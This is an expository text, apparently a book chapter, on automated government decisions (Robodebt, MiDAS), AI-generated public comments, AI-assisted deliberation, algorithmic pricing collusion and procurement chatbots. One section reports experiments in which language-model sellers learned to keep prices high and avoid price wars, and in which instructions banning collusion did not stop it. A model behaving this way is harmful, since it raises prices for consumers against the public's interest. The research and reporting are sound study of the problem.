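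Software compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that people had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. If the two did not match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference online. According to the commission's account, reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia, the department divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights under review if the person did not reply or could not explain the difference. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight, and any apparent overpayment became a debt.

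Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June with no income. The employer's record covers the whole year, so the software divides A$26,000 by 26 and calculates an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The person was entitled to the full A$500, but the software calculates an entitlement of only A$50. It therefore records an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and raises a debt of A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

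This error would not have happened if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, but exact dates would not have helped someone with casual shifts, who might earn A$900 one fortnight and nothing the next. People on benefits often have work like that. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that only about 5% of people who had earnings while on Newstart, the main unemployment payment, had a stable income over the year. Among those on youth payments, it was less than 3%.

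Before Robodebt, officials seldom averaged incomes, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular. Robodebt averaged incomes by default when people did not answer its letters. People now had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010. Those who had moved house might not have received the letter. In 2017 the agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Some debts also carried a 10% penalty or interest, and in 2018 a minister approved a plan to stop certain debtors from leaving the country.

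### What Robodebt cost

The government expected the wider package of welfare checks to save about A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted these figures on the day the commission's report came out and said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from some 526,000 people, as recorded in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

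Not all of them had paid, but the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. It settled a class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in interest. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The royal commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme.

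### Why objections did not stop it

Before the scheme began, the department had evidence that averaging was inaccurate. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, also advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be lawful.

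In January 2015, Social Services repeated its objection. Human Services responded by removing words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from its brief to the minister, Scott Morrison. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March said the government would not change how it assessed income. Bovens and Zouridis had wanted elected politicians to review how agencies turn policy into software. Such a review would have done little here, because the politicians did not get an honest description of the most important step.

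People who appealed to a tribunal sometimes won. On 8 March 2017, the tribunal found that an averaged income was not enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. An official later accepted that not appealing was an admission that the ruling was correct. The public could not easily find first-level rulings like this one, so one person's win did little to help others. Some staff also objected, including Colleen Taylor, a frontline worker who took her concerns to the head of the department.

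The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined the scheme in 2017 but depended on the departments for much of his information. Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then claimed that the scheme had changed to address the concerns in it. The Ombudsman gave weight to the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful in his report, which both departments then used to defend the scheme. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt only in November 2019, when a Federal Court case forced it to concede that the practice was unlawful.

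### Who was held responsible

The Royal Commission found that Morrison had failed in his duty to make sure that the proposal was lawful and that Cabinet knew what it involved. It also criticised several later ministers and senior officials. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

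The Royal Commission had also referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, concludes that two of the officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they made to investigators cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

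In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) wrote that the NACC investigation cleared him of misleading Cabinet. But the NACC asked a narrower question than the Royal Commission, since a minister can fail to check a proposal without being corrupt.

Robodebt's software averaged incomes because officials had decided that it should, unlike the old code at Knight Capital, which did something nobody wanted. None of the findings was about a programming mistake, and testing Robodebt's software against its instructions would have found nothing wrong. The commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to examine. It also suggested a public body to audit such systems. Bovens and Zouridis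 had proposed similar measures 21 years earlier.

### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS. Like Robodebt, it averaged incomes by spreading the pay an employer reported for a quarter over the weeks of that quarter. It went further than Robodebt, which claimed that people owed money, by determining that they had lied.

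When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could make a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case, even though neither an averaged figure nor an unread message shows that someone meant to deceive the agency. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

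The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. The lower error rate suggests that staff caught some mistakes, though they may also have handled different kinds of cases. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

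### How errors build up along a chain

A decision chain can make many mistakes even when each part of it works well. Suppose a benefits agency's software has to find the right person, read that person's pay, assign the pay to the right dates, calculate the benefit and send a letter to the right address. If each of these five links is right 98% of the time, and they fail independently of each other, the chance that all five are right is

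0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.904

or about 90%. In a million cases, about 96,000 would contain at least one error. With ten such links, the chance falls to about 82%.

In practice, failures at different links are often related. A misspelled name might cause errors at every link, so the same few people would suffer most of them. With five links that are each 98% accurate, the share of cases handled entirely correctly could range from 90%, if no two failures fell on the same case, to 98%, if all the failures fell on the same cases. If failures were independent, the share would be about 90.4%, which is close to the worst possible result.

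The assumption of 98% is more doubtful, because a link that works well alone may fail on what it receives from the previous link. In the A$26,000 example, the tax office's yearly total was correct, and the software divided it correctly. The mistake was treating a yearly total as evidence about a single fortnight. If averaging gives the right answer only 5% of the time, as in the department's 2014 analysis, the whole chain can be right at most 5% of the time.

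Appeals can correct only the decisions that people challenge. If one in ten of the 96,000 people affected by errors appeals, and every appeal succeeds, more than 86,000 errors remain.

### Public comments written by software

An agency that invites comments on a draft rule gives people a say before it takes effect. American agencies usually have to consider these comments and respond to the significant points. They do not have to follow the majority, and most do not check who wrote the comments.

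In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office spent several years tracing them, and its 2021 report, *Fake Comments*, concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry spent $4.2 million and produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, in favour of repeal. It hired marketing companies to find supporters, some with offers of prizes, but most of the companies copied names from old lists or fabricated people's consent. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal under made-up names.

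The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay more than $4 million in penalties. The FCC voted 3 to 2 for repeal. There is little reason to think the fake comments decided the vote, but they made it harder to find out what people thought. Ryan Singel of Stanford University analysed about 800,000 comments that were not form letters or duplicates and found that 99.7% of them opposed repeal.

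Many of the 2017 fakes were easy to group because they reused the same sentences. Language models can word each comment differently, which removes that clue. In 2019, the Harvard student Max Weiss used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the federal website received on the proposal, and people in a survey could not reliably tell them from real ones. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew them.

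A comment is harder to judge when a real person agrees to let software write it. In 2025, a campaign against limits on gas appliances in Southern California used an AI-assisted platform to send regulators more than 20,000 messages, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some replied that they had not written anything. People who read and approve a generated letter have taken part in the consultation, perhaps for the first time, but not if the campaign used their names on letters they never saw.

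### Software that reads comments and drafts rules

Agencies also have good reason to use software, since nobody can read 22 million comments carefully. The British government has built a tool called Consult, which uses a language model to find the main themes in consultation responses and sort the responses by theme. In 2025, it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

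Sorting comments by theme works well for counting common opinions, but one unusual comment can matter more than thousands of similar ones. For example, an engineer might point out that a proposed safety valve fails in freezing weather. A tool could sort nearly every comment the way human readers would and still put that one under "concerns about cost". An agency could test for this by planting a few important but unusual comments and checking whether they reach the officials writing the rule.

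Some American agencies have started to use AI to review and draft regulations. In July 2025, the *Washington Post* reported on a tool built by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, to identify regulations that the law did not require. The group hoped to eliminate about half of some 200,000 federal regulations. The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 regulatory sections, and a department employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Gemini, Google's language model, and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule.

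Even if officials rework a draft written by software, it still influences which options they consider. If software also writes and summarises the comments, a rule could go through the whole process with people reading very little of the material. Officials would still sign the rule, but they might not be able to explain in court why they rejected a particular objection. American courts can strike down a rule when an agency's reasons are inadequate.

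### Agents that speak for citizens

Many people never comment on proposed rules because they don't have time or don't know the rules exist. In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would learn their views and vote on laws for them. The citizen could check each vote or let the agent act alone.

Researchers have tested how well software can predict such views. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their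 own answers. In a study of policy proposals from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo found that language models predicted people's choices better than the assumption that they agreed with their preferred candidate on everything.

Whether agents are accurate enough to vote on people's behalf depends on the kind of errors they make. Suppose 52% of people support a bill, and their agents misread 15% of supporters and 15% of opponents. The agents' vote is 51.4% in favour, and the bill still passes. If they misread 20% of supporters but only 10% of opponents, support falls to 46.4% and the bill fails, although the average error is about the same. A small bias in a widely used model could therefore change the result of a close vote without any individual noticing much wrong.

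Kasbah's users could express much of what they wanted as two prices, but a view on housing policy is harder to put into an agent's mandate. People also change their minds when they hear from neighbours who would live with the result. An agent that predicts a person's current view misses such changes, and that person may stop following the issue.

### Software that helps people deliberate

AI can also help citizens discuss a question while leaving the judgment to them. The best-known experiment appears in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age.

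In a typical session, about five people each wrote down an opinion. A language model used these opinions to draft many group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the top statements. The participants ranked these statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group chose between them.

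For comparison, the researchers paid some participants to act as mediators and write group statements. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements also gave dissenting opinions more weight than their share of the group, which suggests that the system did not simply write down the majority's view. A further trial with 200 people, recruited to resemble the British population, gave broadly similar results.

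A 56% preference is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were not professionals. The participants never spoke to each other, and the system did not check whether their claims were true. People who agree on a well-written statement may still disagree about what to do. Even so, each person gave an opinion, criticised the draft and judged the result, which is far more participation than they would have if an agent voted for them.

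In a larger project in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025, residents submitted short ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped sort and summarise the results. Nearly 8,000 people took part and cast more than a million votes. On 2,370 of about 4,000 ideas, at least 80% of those voting agreed. The participants volunteered, so they may not represent the whole county, and local officials still decide which ideas to act on.

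Using AI may also affect who chooses to take part. In a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help to run it, and expected the discussion to be worse. The difference depended on people's attitudes to AI, so a consultation that uses AI to hear from more people could lose some people who distrust AI.

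## Pricing programs that respond to each other, 2011 to 2026

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the only two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) writes that he first thought the prices were a joke.

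He checked the prices every day and worked out what the two sellers' programs were doing. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's, as The Register (2011) reported. A full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268

which is a rise of about 27%. Three rounds multiplied it by about 2.04, so it roughly doubled every three days. Ten rounds after $2,198,177.95, the price reached $23,698,655.93, the peak that The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) dates to 18 April. Then someone at profnath noticed. The next day, profnath was asking $106.23 and bordeebook $134.97, which is still 1.27 times as much.

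The price kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. Each rule was sensible against a rival with a fixed price. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else, and Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* repeats the guess. Bordeebook probably had no copy, so its price had to cover buying one elsewhere if a customer ordered. If bordeebook had also undercut its rival by 0.17%, the price would have halved in about 200 rounds. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped the rise. If the book had started near $40, it would have needed about 46 days to reach $2.2 million, so probably nobody at either shop had looked at the listing for over a month.

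If every shop in town charged 5% too much, the overpricing could last for years, because buyers would find it harder to notice and avoid than a price of $23 million.

### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns €1,000 a day if both charge a high price and €600 a day if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns €1,500 a day until the other responds. If the rival cuts its price the next day and keeps it low for two days, the first station gains €500 on the first day and loses €400 on each of the next two, so it ends up €300 worse off. Owners who expect this response will leave their prices high, even if they have never spoken to each other.

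Whether the price cut pays off depends on how fast the rival responds. If the rival takes a week to notice, the first station gains €3,500 before it loses anything, so the cut is well worth making. If the rival's program responds within an hour, the gain is only about €21. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) points out that software can make high prices more stable in this way. Fast reactions can protect a shop from ever having to compete on price, whereas trading firms race to react first because they profit from each trade they win.

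### Programs that learn to punish a price cut

The owners in this example understand the situation, but Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could arrive at the same behaviour by trial and error. In each period, two programs set their prices, then observed both prices and their own profits. They started with no information about demand and could not communicate.

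Each program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of scores. A row of the table stands for a situation, in this case the two prices charged in the last period. A column stands for a price the program could charge next. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 rows and 3,375 scores. Each score estimates how much profit, now and later, will follow from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program updates one score:

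new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just earned + δ × best score in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate (0.15 in the main experiment) and δ sets how much the next period counts compared with this one (0.95). Suppose the old score is 5, the program has just earned 0.30, and the best score in the next row is 5.2. The part in brackets is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, so the score rises to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 5.24 = 5.036. Because of the last term, a price can earn a good score even when it brings little profit this period, if it leads to a profitable situation in the next.

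In each period, the program charges either the price with the highest score in its row or one chosen at random. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price was still about 67% after 100,000 periods but had fallen below 2% by one million.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues compared profits with two benchmarks. One is the competitive profit, which sellers earn when each charges its best price for a single period, given the other's price. The other is what they would earn if one monopolist set both prices. The measure is

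Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. If the competitive profit is 100, the monopoly profit 200 and the actual profit 185, then Δ is 0.85. That was the average over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment. With other learning and exploration settings, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

High profits could mean that both programs had learned badly. To test this, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both set prices as usual. In sessions where both had settled on a price of 1.78 (the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93), the rival responded to the cut by lowering its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The first program kept its price low too, just above the rival's. Both prices then rose again to their earlier level, in most cases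 within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

Nobody had written a punishment into either program. The economists also lowered δ to make the programs give less weight to future profits, and at 0.35, Δ fell to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, earned little more than the competitive profit. Both results are good evidence that the high prices depended on what would happen after a price cut.

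### Eight years of training, and other objections

In one typical setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that set a price every five minutes would need about eight years, and would charge random prices for much of that time. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the programs had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave them new partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time, but that could still take months at five minutes a period.

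Some economists doubt that such programs are really colluding. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews this dispute. Several studies found that prices can stay high merely because programs stop exploring too early. Another found that the outcome depends on the program's design, and that a program that also works out what its other prices would have earned may end up pricing competitively. The forced price cuts are fairly good evidence against the early-stopping explanation for the programs that Calvano and colleagues built. They can't settle the question of design, since little is known about which designs firms use.

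The market in the experiment was also very simple. Adding sellers weakened collusion without ending it, as Δ fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. In early experiments with human sellers, groups of four or more almost never colluded. When one program's costs were half the other's, Δ was still 0.76. A seller that entered and left the market at random disrupted collusion the most, bringing Δ below 0.60. But the economists tested these complications one at a time, and real shops face them together. A shop may not be able to tell whether its rival has cut a price to win customers or because a supplier has become cheaper. All the sellers also ran the same kind of program, which might make it easier to coordinate.

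### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used Germany's detailed data on petrol prices to study what happened next. Stations did not announce when they started using the software, so the economists inferred it from sudden changes in four habits, such as how many times a day a station changed its price and how fast it responded to competitors. If at least two habits changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

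Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a manager who expects good business may also be more likely to buy software. The economists therefore predicted whether a station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had, because a decision at the brand's headquarters probably depends less on local conditions than a station manager's does.

According to Clark and Ershov's summary, adoption raised margins by about 15%. A margin is the price minus the station's costs, so the effect at the pump was much smaller. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre, 15% more is 1.2 cents. Stations without local competitors gained nothing significant. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them had adopted, and they did not rise when only some had. (Many articles still quote 9% and 28%, which come from the 2020 working paper by Assad and her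 co-authors.)

Better demand forecasting can't easily explain this pattern, because it should also help a station with no rivals, or one whose rivals set prices by hand. After every station in a market had adopted a pricing program, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. This looks like the punishments in the experiment, although ordinary competitors also match lower prices.

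Competing stations may also have been getting pricing advice from the same supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems. Assad and colleagues could not observe which program a station used, so they could not distinguish the effect of different programs adapting to each other from the effect of one supplier advising competing stations. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company acted anticompetitively.

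### Language models as sellers

A language model does not need eight years of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same simulated market for runs of only 300 periods. In every period, each model received recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote down its plans for the next period, and set a price. The researchers instructed each model to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that its competitor was also a program.

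The economists tested two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One repeated that profit was the main goal, and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, where the firms together earned close to what a monopolist would. A shop owner could easily write either version without expecting the choice to affect prices.

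The models' written plans suggest a reason, since 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may have little effect on what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested them. They reset runs to an earlier period, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the model continue. It then charged substantially more. The August 2026 version of their paper reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much later model.

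Lee's October 2026 preprint addresses the objection that all the sellers were the same. It tests markets of four sellers, using cheap models from four companies with as little reasoning as each company's settings allow. Four Claude sellers earned 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, four Gemini sellers 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers earned none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Among the mixed markets, only the one with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average market of identical sellers, so mixing models did not reduce collusion in general.

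In the mixed markets, the Gemini seller tended to open with the highest price, while the Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. An investigator looking for the firm that raised prices might therefore find the one that gained least. The models tested were the cheapest on offer, and stronger ones could behave differently.

Telling a model not to collude may not help much. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related experiment in which language models choose how much to produce. According to Lee, banning collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but a system that enforced rules from outside did.

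### Why competition law fits badly

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European law likewise requires an agreement or a concerted practice. Software doesn't make these laws harder to apply when people have made the agreement themselves. In 2015, for example, David Topkins pleaded guilty to agreeing with other sellers to fix the prices of posters on Amazon and using pricing programs to carry out the agreement.

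If two shops each install a program and tell it to make money, they have not agreed to anything, even if their prices end up where a cartel would have set them. Clark and Ershov conclude that this would be legal in most countries. Courts have tolerated tacit collusion partly because people seemed to be bad at it, and the experiments weaken that reason. It is also unclear what a court should order. It can order two managers to stop meeting, but it can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the price posted across the road, since responding to rivals' prices is how competition normally works.

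Joseph Harrington and other economists have suggested that the law should look at the pricing rule instead. An authority can't inspect the rule in a human manager's head, but it can obtain a program and test it. Calvano and colleagues make a similar proposal. Using their method, an investigator could feed the program a rival's price cut and record the size and length of its response. Deciding which responses are illegal would be harder, since a rule against matching price cuts would protect high prices.

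Language models make this harder because, like the trading models that learn, they have no written rule to read, and a small change in their instructions might change the result of a test. Companies may still have to answer for their models. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad was warning companies about how prosecutors will treat such excuses, but prosecutors still have to prove an agreement.

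### RealPage and shared software

The largest cases so far involve a company acting as an intermediary between competitors. RealPage, based in Texas, sells software that recommends rents. Landlords supplied it with private data, including the rents tenants had agreed to pay, and the software used data from competing landlords to recommend a rent for each flat. Landlords could reject a recommendation or set the software to accept it automatically.

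Renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators after ProPublica reported on the software in October 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), say the lawsuit alleged price fixing and an exchange of sensitive information. These claims fit existing law more easily than anything in the experiments, because landlords had signed contracts with RealPage and sent it their data. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a company they all deal with.

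In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case over hotel rooms in Las Vegas. It found that the hotels' licences for the same pricing software did not by themselves restrain trade. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data. Using the same program as a competitor is therefore probably not illegal in itself, at least under federal law.

The Justice Department had sued RealPage separately in August 2024. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents, and any of their private data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old. RealPage accepted a monitor but paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. A judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

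In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved the renters' settlements, worth $359,925,000 before fees and costs. They cover people who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 at properties licensed to use RealPage's software. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, says the settling defendants denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices. The court did not decide whether anyone broke the law. Some government cases continued separately. In September 2026, the District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million, according to Monterose (2026), in *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

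Renters could object to the settlements in writing and ask to speak at the hearing on 15 October, which gave them more say in the compensation than they ever had in how the software set their rents.

### State laws on shared algorithms

New York and California changed their laws without waiting for the courts. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that recommends prices or lease terms by analysing data collected from several landlords, even if the data are public. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech.

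California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes suing under the state's competition law easier, because plaintiffs no longer have to include facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent decisions by the sellers.

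Not every state has followed. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill on rent-setting software in May 2025, partly because he feared it would reduce the supply of rental homes.

Both new laws are aimed at software that competitors share. They would do little about two shops whose separate programs had learned to punish each other's price cuts, the situation Calvano and colleagues studied. The laws' effect is less clear when two shops independently use the same language model. The shops might well have a common algorithm under California's definition, but someone would still have to prove an agreement or coercion.

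### What sellers gain and what buyers can see

Sellers have good reasons to use pricing software even if it never leads to collusion. A shop with 10,000 products can't pay someone to check every competitor's price each hour. Software can also lower a price quickly when goods aren't selling, which helps buyers too. More than a third of the sellers in one sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing by 2015, according to research that Calvano and colleagues cite. Clark and Ershov report that software developers told prospective customers that most users let the programs run without human intervention. In those shops, people don't decide each price, though someone still chooses the program and its limits.

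A buyer who sees only a $20 price cannot tell whether it came from a manager, a fixed rule like profnath's or a model that has learned to avoid price wars. Comparing shops does not answer the question, because competition and collusion both tend to produce similar prices. Even Assad and her co-authors, with detailed data on every station, had to guess which ones used software. Firms also have a legal reason not to explain their pricing. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice to disclose nothing publicly about pricing algorithms, since regulators could treat the disclosure as a form of communication with competitors. This advice may reduce the risk of collusion through public signals, but it also keeps customers from finding out how a shop sets its prices.

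Since November 2025, businesses in New York have generally had to disclose next to a price that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. They don't need this label if their program only tracks competitors' prices.

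## Companies automate purchasing, insurance claims and hiring, 2019 to 2026

Companies automate buying for much the same reason shops automate pricing. A large company may have thousands of suppliers, most of which sell it minor goods and services, such as carts or vehicle repairs. If a buyer spends two days bargaining over a contract and saves $300, the buyer's time costs the company more than that. Large companies therefore tend to send small suppliers standard terms without negotiating.

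Health insurers have the same problem with small medical claims, and employers have it with job applications. Paying a person to review each case carefully costs more than the case seems to be worth. Software makes each case cheap to process, but the review may not be careful.

### A chatbot bargains with Walmart's suppliers

Pactum, a start-up with Estonian founders, sells large companies a program that bargains with their small suppliers by text chat. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, describes the setup. Pactum's staff ask what the company wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these it would trade for one another, and which limits the program must never cross. The answers form the program's mandate. The program then asks the supplier about its priorities and looks for the deal that is worth most to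 the company and still acceptable to the supplier. It also repeats suppliers' words back to them so that they feel listened to, a tactic that a former FBI negotiator teaches.

Bargaining over several terms can help both sides. Suppose a repair firm has a $100,000 contract with a retailer, which can end it at a month's notice. A longer notice period would be worth $2,000 to the firm, because it could safely hire another mechanic, and would cost the retailer $500 in lost flexibility. If the firm gives a 1.5% discount ($1,500) in return, it gains $500 and the retailer gains $1,000. Kasbah's agents could not have reached this deal because they bargained only over price.

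Later payment is a more doubtful gain. If the repair firm borrows at 10% and waits 20 extra days for its $100,000, the delay costs it about $550 but saves a retailer that borrows at 4% only about $220. Together they lose money, unless the firm needed something else that the retailer could provide cheaply.

Walmart first tried the program in Canada, with suppliers of goods it doesn't resell. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) summarises the results, which *Harvard Business Review* published in 2022. The pilot lasted three months and involved 89 suppliers and five Walmart buyers. The program reached agreement with 64% of suppliers, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

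Sources disagree about what the 64% is a share of. Talking Logistics reports deals with 64% of 100 suppliers that Walmart invited, while ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports deals with 64% of those that took part. Walmart therefore made either 64 deals or about 57, both far above the target. After extending the program to the United States, Chile and South Africa, Walmart reportedly made deals with 68% of suppliers and saved 3%.

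These numbers come from Walmart and Pactum, and the savings are harder to judge than the number of deals. Some suppliers would probably have agreed to a discount if Walmart had asked for one in a short email. To know what the chatbot added, Walmart would have to compare suppliers that used the chatbot with similar suppliers that received, for example, only that email.

Walmart's software bargains with vendors' human representatives, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*. A small firm that negotiates with Walmart once or twice a year faces software that can hold 2,000 negotiations at once and adjust its tactics after each one. This is an extreme agent quality gap, because the suppliers in these talks had no program of their own.

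About 75% of suppliers preferred Walmart's chatbot to a person, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. The preference is easy to believe, because suppliers could think about an offer for as long as they liked and many had never had much attention from a human buyer, although those who want to keep Walmart as a customer have some reason to praise its software. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* notes that firms without an existing contract often suspect buyers of using automated negotiations only to frighten current suppliers into lowering their prices.

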